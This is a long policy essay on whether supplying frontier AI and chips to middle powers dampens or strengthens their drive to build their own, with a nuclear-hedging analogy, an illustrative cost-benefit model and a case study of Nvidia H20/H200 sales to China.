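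Researchers disagree about how much nuclear latency benefits a state. Mehta and Whitlark's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) tested the common belief that latent states enjoy some of the advantages of nuclear powers, and found less support for it than its popularity would suggest. Fuhrmann was more positive in *Influence without Arms* (2024). He writes that a state with no bomb might deter an attack by threatening to build one in response, by being able to build one during a long war and use it later, or by leaving its enemies unsure whether it already has one. His statistics and case studies indicate that latency strengthens deterrence and influence but can also provoke conflict and arms races.

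Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) studies nuclear latency as a bargaining tool. A state can offer to stay non-nuclear in return for something it wants, such as a firmer alliance. This works best when the state has some nuclear technology but isn't close to a bomb, because others have to believe both its threat to build one and its promise not to. They won't believe the threat if the state has almost no nuclear technology, or the promise if it is weeks from a bomb and could break its word at any time.

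Applied to AI, the bargain would be "supply us properly or we will build our own". Most middle powers couldn't make that threat credible because a frontier programme costs too much. The threat also works only if it worries the supplier. Leicht expects many people in Washington and San Francisco to dismiss a European project as one more failed attempt to catch up, which he counts as an advantage because they might not bother to block its chip supply. But if they aren't worried enough to block the project, they won't offer much to prevent it either.

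### Japan

Japan has had good reasons to want a bomb since China tested one in October 1964. That December, the prime minister, Eisaku Satō, told the American ambassador that it was only common sense to have nuclear weapons if the other side did. In January 1965 President Johnson assured him that Japan could rely on American protection. Satō later announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Nevertheless, a 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that Japan keep the economic and technical potential to produce them, whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan ratified the treaty in 1976.

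Foreign supply did a lot to create that potential. Japan bought American reactors and enriched uranium, and a French company helped design its first reprocessing plant, at Tōkai. The Carter administration objected to the plant in 1977 because it would separate plutonium from fuel of American origin, but agreed to let it run. In a 1988 agreement, the United States gave Japan advance consent for thirty years of reprocessing. Japan began enriching uranium commercially in 1992, which gave it both routes to bomb material, though all of this work was under international inspection.

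At the end of 2023 Japan had about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium at home and 36 tonnes in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb, so the domestic stock alone could in principle make about a thousand. Japan would also have to build a warhead, and an internal government study reported by the newspaper *Sankei* in 2006 estimated that a prototype would take three to five years, longer than the months people often cite.

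Japan has an obvious civilian motive for its nuclear programme, because it has very little fuel of its own. But some of its politicians have been open about a military motive too. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, said in 2011 that Japan's nuclear plants mattered partly because they would let it make a warhead fairly quickly.

Japan is therefore the best example of generous supply producing a hedge instead of a bomb. The reason Japan stopped there is less clear. It had American protection, a public with memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a trading economy that sanctions would have badly damaged, any of which might have been enough. Most likely, supply gave Japan the means to build a bomb while the alliance weakened its motive. If so, supplying the same technology to an unprotected country would be much riskier. AI companies and their governments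 rarely offer anything like that alliance, and they usually keep the right to end the access they sell.

### What an AI hedge would consist of

By analogy with Levite's definition of nuclear hedging, an AI hedge is a set of assets that a state deliberately keeps so that it could develop frontier AI fairly quickly if it decided to. The relevant assets seem to be computing power, trained staff, a national developer close behind the frontier, and control over something the supplier needs.

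Computing power is the closest equivalent to an enrichment plant. The buildings and grid connections last for decades and are slow to replace. Leicht estimates that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. In an emergency, a state that already had the sites and power supply could skip much of that wait, but it would still have to buy up-to-date chips.

**Trained staff** can move to a new project within weeks. Leicht describes hiring from American laboratories as a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage, because the people hired bring methods with them. He expects such hiring to work less well as the laboratories divide up their secrets and hand more work to AI agents. Engineers without good coding agents would also be much slower, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models to develop rival ones.

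A national developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, which Leicht calls a fast-follower, keeps the staff and the chips in use. Leicht objects that a developer working independently will spend almost as much as a frontier laboratory to arrive four months later, while one that saves money by imitating frontier models needs access to them. If the United States withholds its best models, the follower has nothing to imitate, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper.

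Leicht accepts that a follower still weakens the Americans' bargaining position a little and provides secure models for work that doesn't need the frontier. A follower is also useful if access is open today but closes later, a case he passes over quickly.

**Control over something the supplier needs** lets a state gain access to frontier AI without building its own. The usual example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht by guywj, concedes that ASML alone has given Europe almost no leverage and has mostly attracted American pressure, since Washington can retaliate over defence, finance or trade. It proposes that middle powers pool their assets, including South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. If the coalition held, it could bargain for access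 at a small fraction of $500 billion. If it fell apart, its members would have learned at little expense that they couldn't have managed the larger project either.

### A hedge against a moving target

The main objection to comparing the two kinds of hedge is that a nuclear hedge keeps its value. Japan's plutonium will still be usable in decades, whereas Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), describes frontier models as becoming sub-frontier within a few months of release.

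Suppose a state hedges by buying enough chips to complete a frontier-scale training run in four months, then waits. If the compute used in frontier runs grows fourfold each year, a frontier run on the same chips would take 16 months after one year and more than five years after two. Better methods would still let the state train a better model on those chips each year, but that model would fall further and further behind the best one, even though the hedge was meant to keep the state close to the frontier.

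To avoid falling further behind, the state has to keep buying chips, training models and paying researchers at roughly the pace of the frontier laboratories. Keeping open the option to build frontier AI therefore costs nearly as much as building it, whereas Japan could build its plants and wait. This also makes AI hedging hard to recognise, because a serious hedger's spending, chips and training runs would look much like those of a country that had decided to build.

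Leicht concludes that half measures are pointless if the frontier matters as much as people fear. Reed, summarizing their interview, calls a country's own frontier model "the only true hedge" if access deals fail. Everything else is a bet that the frontier won't matter so much or that the Americans will stay reasonable.

### Deterring a cut-off

However, a government may hedge only to make its supplier more reluctant to cut it off, without wanting to reach the frontier at all. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), which draws on a workshop held five days after the American order, reports that sovereignty may increasingly serve this purpose. It predicts that countries will combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case that access fails, and will look for leverage in minerals, cheap energy,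 valuable data or the size of their markets. This fits the description of hedging fairly exactly, though it rests on experts' impressions rather than a count of what governments have done.

Such a hedge doesn't have to keep up with the frontier. A mineral deposit, for example, is worth no less to the supplier when a new model comes out. But a state may be able to use this leverage only once, because the supplier will then look for another source. The Stanford memo calls this kind of leverage a depreciating asset for that reason. It is most useful as a threat that the state doesn't have to carry out.

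Deterrence also works only if the supplier is thinking about the country making the threat. Leicht argues that the June order was a response to American worries about cybersecurity and that officials in Washington barely considered its effect on allies. Threats from The Hague or Seoul would not have changed a decision made with so little attention to their interests. He proposes giving American companies a reason to object. If Anthropic had promised a country equal access in return for a data centre there, the company would have a contract to defend, and someone would at least raise that country's interests before the next order went out.

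A fallback that limits the damage from a cut-off is useful even against a careless supplier. Downloaded models and enough chips to run them would keep a tax office or a hospital working. They would only have to meet the hospital's needs, which change more slowly than the frontier. How well this works depends on how far the fallback models lag behind the frontier. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), an earlier essay by Leicht, points out that locking up a frontier model achieves little if others soon reproduce it, but gives the owner much more leverage if they can't. With a lag of a few months, a fallback would probably be adequate for most civilian work, though not for cyber defence.

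## Where the views part: one recipient's decision worked through with numbers

A government deciding whether to build a frontier model has to weigh its chance of success, the cost of trying, and what it can already get from abroad. The competing views about supply all concern this decision, so a simple calculation can express them as different assumptions about the same few quantities. The calculation below is an original illustration and uses made-up numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

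### The basic choice

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | Value to the country of having no advanced AI | 0 |
| Vs | Value of supplied AI | 60 |
| Vf | Value of a frontier model of its own | 100 |
| q and C | Chance that building succeeds, and its cost, without supply | 0.5 and 40 |
| q′ and C′ | The same two quantities with supply | 0.55 and 35 |
| p | Chance of a cut-off | varies |
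| L | Extra loss if a cut-off comes | 40 |

Without supply, a country that doesn't build stays at V0. If it builds, it has a chance q of reaching Vf, so its expected gain is q(Vf − V0) − C. That is 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10, so the country builds.

With supply, a country that doesn't build can expect W = (1 − p)Vs + p(V0 − L). A cut-off leaves the country worse off by L than if it had never had the AI, because its ministries have reorganised their work around it. With these numbers, W = 60 − 100p. A country that builds and fails still has its foreign supply, so success adds only Vf − W. The gain from building is therefore q′(Vf − W) − C′.

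If the country trusts its supplier completely (p = 0), the gain from building is 0.55 × 40 − 35 = −13, so it doesn't build. If it sees a 50% chance that the supplier will cut off the same foreign model (p = 0.5), W falls to 10 and the gain is 0.55 × 90 − 35 = 14.5, which is more than the country would gain from building without any supply.

Building becomes worthwhile for the country when p passes about 0.24, but its incentive to build exceeds what it would be without supply only when p passes about 0.42. Between those two points the country builds, but its incentive is weaker than if the supplier had refused to sell. A supplier that saw the programme might well think, wrongly, that its exports had strengthened the incentive.

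Supply dampens the drive whenever the gain with supply is smaller than the gain without it. Rearranging the two expressions gives the condition:

q(W − V0) > (q′ − q)(Vf − W) + (C − C′)

The left side is Arrow's replacement effect. Supply shrinks the prize by W − V0, and the country had a chance q of winning it. The right side measures how supply helps a builder, by improving the odds of winning what remains of the prize and by lowering the cost. At p = 0 the left side is 30 and the right side is 7, so supply weakens the drive. At p = 0.5 they are 5 and 9.5, so supply strengthens it.

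*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) offers a more elaborate model, in which a government divides a budget among data, computing power, models and local norms, and also chooses how open to be to foreign technology. Each step toward openness brings less benefit than the last but adds the same exposure to risk, so the government stops where one more step would bring as much risk as benefit. In the equations, the two choices don't affect each other, so a country spends the same on its own models however much foreign AI it uses. The model therefore can't show whether supply changes the drive to build.

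The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the gain from building in each case.

| Assumption changed | No supply | Supply, p = 0 | Supply, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −13 | 14.5 |
| Supplied AI is worth 20, not 60 | 10 | 9 | 25.5 |
| Supply cuts the cost of building to 10, not 35 | 10 | 12 | 39.5 |
| Building costs 400, or 350 with supply | −350 | −328 | −300.5 |
| A frontier model is worth 300, not 100 | 110 | 97 | 124.5 |
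| The supplier cuts off anyone who builds | 10 | −40 | 10 |

### How good second best is

If the supplied AI is worth only 20, it hardly dampens the drive, and a 3 per cent chance of a cut-off is enough to cancel that small effect. Charging too much has the same result as selling a poor model. If AI worth 60 comes at a price that leaves the recipient only 20, the gain from building is again 9.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, expects something like this in Europe. She argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that American laboratories and cloud companies would capture most of the value of European industrial AI, and that Europe should build its own technology. She also thinks people exaggerate how much frontier models matter to Europe. In the model, losing that value to American companies raises the incentive to build a frontier model, but the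 incentive falls if frontier models matter less. Her argument therefore supports European data centres more clearly than a European rival to OpenAI.

Leicht thinks a second-best model may be worth much less than its test scores suggest, because countries use AI to compete. He compares this competition to high-frequency trading, where firms pay for enormous infrastructure to gain microseconds. A model that is 95 per cent as good could be worth far less than 95 per cent as much if a rival has the better one.

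The answer also depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with the best closed models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 took full control of its target on none of 41 recent flaws in browser software, while the most capable closed models averaged about 20. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less out of them. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. Many organisations would benefit more from fixing those failings than from using a better model.

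Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that two variables should guide middle powers. One is the speed of frontier progress, and the other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. These variables give four scenarios. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the motive and the means to restrict its best systems. Judging by their names, the other scenarios are a large gap with slower progress ("Tiered Access"), a small gap with fast progress ("Transform or Die") and a small gap with slower progress ("Adopt for Advantage").

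If the supplied AI is about as good as the open alternatives, the frontier premium is Vf − Vs. A small premium then makes supply a good substitute. But it also means a country refused all supply could download a decent open model, so V0 is no longer zero. If V0 were 30, the gain from building without supply would be 0.5 × 70 − 40 = −5, so there would be no drive for supply to dampen.

Faster progress mostly raises the cost of building, since a country has to spend more to reach the frontier and keep spending to stay there. Winter-Levy and his co-authors note that the two variables can also move together, because progress that depends heavily on computing power favours whoever has the most. In Chokepoint World, supplied AI would be worth less and a cut-off would be more likely, and both strengthen the wish to build. With Vs at 20 and p at 0.5, the gain is 25.5, but it would disappear if the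 cost of building rose from 35 to above about 60, which fast progress could easily cause.

### How much supply helps a builder

In the basic case, supply raises the chance of success by five percentage points and cuts the cost by an eighth. It would have to do far more to strengthen the drive of a country that trusts its supplier completely, because the supplied AI is a good substitute and leaves the country little to gain from frontier capability. The cost would have to fall from 40 to below 12. Better odds alone could never be enough, because even certain success would bring a gain of only 5.

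If the supplied product is a poor substitute, however, worth only 20, it strengthens the drive as soon as it brings the cost below 34. The riskiest exports are therefore those that help a lot with a training run but are of little use to ordinary users. India's CIRUS reactor was an extreme example, since it made plutonium for a bomb but could not substitute for one. Some chips may come close to this, although a chip that can train a model can usually run one too.

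### How far the recipient trusts the supplier

The value of p depends on the recipient's opinion of the supplier, whatever the supplier intends. Woodward and Rogoyski think the June 2026 order turned dependence on American models from a theoretical risk into a demonstrated one. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, goes further and expects access to frontier AI to become scarce and selective, which would undermine countries whose plans rely on good-enough models. Neither source gives a probability, and one episode is too little evidence to estimate one.

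Small yearly risks of a cut-off add up, though. A 5 per cent chance each year comes to about 23 per cent over five years, just below the point where building becomes worthwhile in the basic case. A 10 per cent yearly chance comes to 41 per cent, almost exactly the point where supply stops dampening the drive. These totals overstate the danger somewhat, because a cut-off in the fifth year would do less damage than one in the first.

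The damage from a cut-off matters as much as its likelihood. The economist Tera Allas's *AI and sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as insurance, worth buying only if the expected damage exceeds the price. It also argues that people underestimate the alternatives: a similar product, another way of making the same thing, an older technology, or starting from scratch. If Madagascar stopped selling vanilla, the world would use the synthetic flavouring it mostly uses already. If such alternatives reduced L to zero, so that a cut-off merely put the country back where it started, supply would dampen the drive until p reached about 0.70.

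After a cut-off, the expected gain from building a frontier model depends on how much of the loss the model could still undo. If the country stays at −40 until it has a frontier model, the expected gain is 42. If the disruption is a one-off loss that the country has already suffered, the gain is 20. That is still twice the gain for a country that was never supplied, because the help it received before the cut-off has made building cheaper and more likely to succeed.

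A supplier can try to prevent all this by threatening to cut off anyone who builds. A country that tries and fails then has nothing, so building is worth 0.55 × 100 − 35 = 20 in total. Staying a customer is worth W, so the gain from building is 20 − W. At p = 0 the threat lowers the gain by 27, from −13 to −40, but at p = 0.5 it lowers it by only 4.5, because a country that already expects to lose its access has little reason to fear the threat. These figures assume that the builder doesn't yet rely on the supply. If it does, and would also suffer the loss L, the gain falls to −58 at p = 0 and −8 at p = 0.5.

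The value of p isn't fixed, either. The research group Forethought argues that the more middle powers use frontier AI, the more it costs the companies to cut them off. But heavier use also makes the recipient more vulnerable, and if that doubled L to 80, p would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.36 to leave W unchanged.

### Whether the recipient can afford to build

When building costs 400, nobody builds, whatever the supplier does. Supply reduces the expected loss from building from 350 to 328, so by the formula it strengthens the incentive, but it doesn't change the decision. Most middle powers are probably in this position. At the $500 billion that Leicht quoted to Reed, an allied project with an even chance of success would pay off only if a frontier model were worth over $1 trillion more than what the allies would have anyway.

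Delay weakens the case for building. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of reaching the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. In the basic case without supply, the country gains 10 if it builds now. If the cost doubled to 80 while it delayed, and the benefits stayed the same, building would lose it 30.

The opposite case is a country that values a frontier model at 300, perhaps because it expects a conflict with its supplier. It builds with or without supply, since even a trusted supplier lowers its gain only from 110 to 97, and China is unlikely to trust the United States as a supplier. Supply can change the decision only for countries between these extremes, which want a frontier model enough to consider building one and can barely afford it. There may be few of these countries, but the number could grow if countries built together, since ten that shared a cost of 400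 equally would each pay 40, as in the basic case. That would work only if all ten could use the model and none held back in the hope that the others would pay.

### What the model leaves out

Real governments have more than two options. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several options between renting a model and training one from scratch, such as running a private copy, licensing a commercial model to train further, or adapting an open one. A government may also buy first while it trains people to build later. Vietnam combines its own platforms and cloud with technology from Nvidia, NTT Data and Huawei, and works with the Canadian institute Mila to develop its researchers. The two-option model would count Vietnam as not building, although it is acquiring some of what it would need to build.

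The model also leaves out prestige. If announcing a national programme were worth 15 to a president regardless of the outcome, the gain would rise from −13 to 2, and even a country with a perfectly reliable supplier would build. Alliances can have the opposite effect, because a country may give up its own ambitions for a closer relationship. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as having traded its hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI, using its capital and energy to get good terms.

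A second supplier could matter more than either. Suppose two suppliers offer equally good AI, each has an even chance of cutting the country off, and their decisions are unrelated. The country loses access only if both cut it off, so p falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the gain from building falls from 14.5 to 0.75. In practice, switching costs money, and the United States and China might well restrict their models for similar reasons at about the same time.

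Suppliers also respond to what recipients do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own innovation, while lenient ones let the rival get round them. The first result matches the basic case at p = 0, where refusing to sell leads the country to build. In a RAND model, competing blocs develop AI, deploy it and reinvest the proceeds, and under some conditions followers can never catch up. A government that believed this would have a reason to start early, which a model of a single decision can't represent.

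Finally, the model treats the country as one decision-maker, but firms do most of the building. Mistral can train a larger model because it expects businesses to buy it, even if the French government would not have paid for it. Mistral considers its own costs and revenue, which leave out much of what a frontier model might be worth to France.

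## What happened when China was offered second-tier chips

In 2025 and 2026 the United States twice agreed to let Nvidia sell China AI chips weaker than its best, first the H20 and then the much stronger H200. Chinese technology companies tried to buy them in large numbers, but the Chinese government let in only some because it wanted Chinese chipmakers to have the customers. This is the closest any case comes to testing Howard Lutnick's argument that decent American chips would keep China from relying on its own, but it is a poor test because so few of the chips arrived and the sales kept stopping.

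### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American export limits. Some Chinese firms had built their AI infrastructure around it by April 2025, when the Trump administration stopped the sales. The halt came without warning, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of Chinese commentary by Wang and Delach, two student analysts at CSET. The administration promised new licences in July.

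In the same month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. State media warned that foreign chips might let someone spy on, track or shut down Chinese systems. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor, but officials advised companies not to buy it. In August, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked in a commentary how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof.

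The security worry behind the summons was probably partly sincere, even though the summons was convenient for Huawei. American politicians have discussed tracking chips after export, and by November 2026 one Senate proposal would have had the Commerce Department do so, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In any case, Chinese buyers had learned within four months that either government could take the H20 away from them.

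### The H200 in 2026

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government collects its share through a 25 per cent tariff, which Nvidia pays when it brings the chips into the United States from their Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, before they go to China.

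The H200 was a far more generous offer than the H20. It was two product generations behind Nvidia's latest chips, but MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes it as more than six times as powerful as the H20. It was also well ahead of anything China could make, so it would have failed John Moolenaar's test that exported chips should be only marginally better than Chinese ones.

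Washington set out the conditions in January 2026. Officials would review each application separately, an outside laboratory would check the chips' performance, and Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many as it sold to American customers. In early February the State Department held up exports by pressing for tighter terms and a national security review. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy the chips.

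Beijing imposed its own limits on H200 purchases. In January it approved orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, while steering smaller companies towards Chinese chips. It also considered making companies buy a quota of domestic chips with each H200 order. By July officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should give priority to Chinese chips for running them. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that a huge stock of H200s was waiting in Hong Kong.

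| Date | Reported number of H200s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | About 400,000 approved by Beijing for three companies | MERICS |
| July 2026 | Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 | AsiaOne |
| Months before November 2026 | About 10,000 obtained by each of several companies | AsiaOne |
| Early November 2026 | About 600,000 held in Hong Kong | AsiaOne |

These numbers aren't entirely consistent. A company with approval to buy chips hasn't necessarily ordered them, and Wang and Delach note that the three companies hadn't turned their January approvals into purchases at the time of writing. The second-to-last figure also comes from just one anonymous person, and the last from two.

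Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At a guessed price of $20,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 60,000 to 120,000 chips, which is plausible if several companies got about 10,000 each and a few others got some. The $2.4 billion can't include most of the Hong Kong stock, which would be worth at least $12 billion at the same prices. Nvidia either sold most of those chips in earlier quarters or still owned them at the end of this one.

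### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed over chips that may have ended up in China. Huang returned to the job later that month, after President Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring him back.

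The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department had released new export rules. They probably didn't cause the halt, because they are mostly about other ways of getting chips. The department's export-control bureau said they were meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the existing limits by renting computing power in other countries (BIS, 2026). Nvidia may have seen little point in sending more chips while 600,000 were stuck in Hong Kong.

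Renting chips had been legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 official opinion that providing computing power over the internet did not count as an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips that it could not have imported.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November and applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Those already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send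 advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs nearly 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer has twice that many comparable chips. A data centre could stay under the limit and still rent out enough chips for a research project, but not for a frontier-scale training run.

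This could deprive China of more computing power than the end of H200 shipments. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. How much of this China loses depends on how thoroughly the United States enforces the rule.

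Beijing's reaction was loud at first and then restrained. On 17 November the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The same day, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. A week later the commerce ministry extended a pause on its restrictions on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, so letting the pause expire would have been an easy way to retaliate.

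The Straits Times quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, as saying that Beijing was being patient and recognised that different American agencies have "different practices". He had a point, since the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule that the Commerce Department issued. But a Chinese company planning a data centre can't rely on a supplier whose policy depends on which agency prevails.

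### What the companies tried to buy

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia chips after the H20 halt and the security summons. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 but comply with American rules. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. It isn't clear how many will arrive, because Chinese companies need their own government's approval even for chips that Washington allows.

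Prices are better evidence of the shortage than orders, because companies that expect to receive only part of an order can ask for more than they need. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (over $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy, cost over 20 million yuan. Companies would be unlikely to pay this much if Huawei's chips could do the same work.

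While licences for Nvidia's H200 were held up in early 2026, Alibaba went ahead with the Zhenwu 810E, its own chip for training and running models. It wanted the H200 as well, which makes sense for a company whose supply had already stopped once.

### The argument inside China

Wang and Delach studied what official and semi-official Chinese publications wrote about whether to buy the H200. These publications are a good guide to what the government wants companies to hear, but a weaker one to what the companies think.

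The case for buying the chips was that China had plenty of engineers and ideas but too little computing power. A shortage slows training, which means fewer experiments and later models, and it limits how many people can use the models. In official media, a *People's Daily* interview in July 2025 conceded that the Nvidia chip available to China couldn't meet the needs of training models with a trillion parameters, and *Securities Times* reported that companies still preferred Nvidia's H100 and H200 for heavy training work. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the Chinese semiconductor industry's own association, said that imports could relieve the pressure on AI research.

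The main objection was that Washington could stop the supply again. In December 2025, soon after Trump approved the H200, *Economic Daily* argued that temporarily loosening the restrictions couldn't repair the trust that erratic American policy had damaged, and that Chinese firms would still have to worry about the next interruption. Wang and Delach connect this distrust to the H20 halt eight months earlier. Their interpretation would fit the view that a cut-off makes a recipient want its own technology, but *Economic Daily* was complaining about American policy in general. The security concerns about the H20 also carried over to the H200.

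Another objection was that each H200 sold would take away some of the sales, experience with large installations and user complaints that Chinese chipmakers needed to improve. A further objection was that if Chinese engineers wrote the next generation of models for Nvidia's CUDA software, moving them to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, would become more expensive every year. *People's Daily* wanted China to build its own software tools for this reason.

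Lutnick would have agreed with nearly all of this. The Chinese commentators opposed buying the chips because they expected the sales to do what he hoped. This is a serious problem for the dampening argument when the recipient sees the supplier as a rival, because the stronger the argument is, the more reason the recipient's government has to refuse the chips.

Beijing restricted the foreign chips and subsidised its own, roughly as Clayton and colleagues' economic model predicts, but it made an exception for companies that train large models. MERICS interprets the January approvals as a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions, since the leading AI developers still couldn't keep up without Nvidia's chips.

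### Huawei's gains

The Chinese chip industry grew quickly during these two years. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 per cent, while Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 of these chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, an increase of 86 per cent, in a market of about 2 million, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's summary of the same data.

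| | First half of 2025 (implied) | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,211,000 | 678,000 | −533,000 |
| Huawei | 308,000 | 572,000 | +264,000 |

Huawei's gain was therefore about half of Nvidia's loss. Cambricon and the chip divisions of Alibaba and Baidu sold many of the other Chinese chips. By July 2026 Chinese companies together had more than half of the market, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Huang said that Nvidia's share was about 95 per cent before the export controls, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported a forecast of further gains for both companies.

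Counting chips makes the Chinese makers look stronger than they are, because it treats a chip that can't match an H200 as equal to one that can. The counts are also uncertain. IDC's growth figures imply that Huawei shipped about 300,000 AI chips in the first half of 2025, whereas Moolenaar's letter put Huawei's output for the whole year at no more than 200,000. IDC may be including smaller chips or ones that Huawei made earlier.

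Huang blames American export controls for Nvidia's decline, and they must explain much of the fall from 95 per cent. They explain the most recent drop less convincingly. In the first half of 2025 the United States allowed H20 sales until April and then stopped them. In the first half of 2026 it allowed a much better chip, yet Nvidia sold 44 per cent fewer chips than a year earlier. American delays were partly responsible, but so was Beijing's refusal to let the chips in.

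Public money also helped. Wang and Delach put Beijing's subsidies for domestic chipmaking at up to $70 billion, which is only twice the list price of the graphics cards that three Chinese companies ordered from Nvidia. The subsidies can't be a response to the H20 halt alone, because Beijing's national chip funds go back to 2014.

All this makes it hard to estimate how much the American controls themselves encouraged Chinese innovation. Comparing the companies that the controls affected with similar companies that they didn't, before and after each rule change, would partly measure Chinese industrial policy, because Beijing gave many of the affected companies subsidies and customers at the same time. Some of Huawei's 86 per cent growth also came from Chinese policy, since Beijing was turning away Huawei's competitor. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation because a company can file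 more of them and still be unable to make a chip as good as the H200.

### The chips that train the models

None of this directly measures the drive for frontier models. In China, that drive partly conflicts with the push for domestic chips, because Chinese developers could train better models sooner if they could buy more Nvidia chips.

Chinese developers have mostly trained their best models on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a chip Nvidia had cut down to meet earlier American limits. In July 2026 Li still described Nvidia as dominant in frontier training, even though Chinese chips had taken most of the market. Huawei's growth therefore seems to have come mainly from less demanding work, such as running finished models.

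Beijing rationed chips along the same division, letting companies have H200s for training but telling them to prefer Chinese chips for running models. This would give Huawei a large market without holding back the leading developers too much. If Beijing had cared only about replacing Nvidia, it would have kept the H200 out altogether.

Even the small numbers it let in are useful for training. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, and training uses perhaps 40 per cent of that speed. On these assumptions, a company with 10,000 H200s could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in 17 days and GPT-5's in just over six months. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could in principle repeat the much larger training run for Grok 4 in less than a month, but no single developer would get all of them, and coordinating that many would be very difficult.

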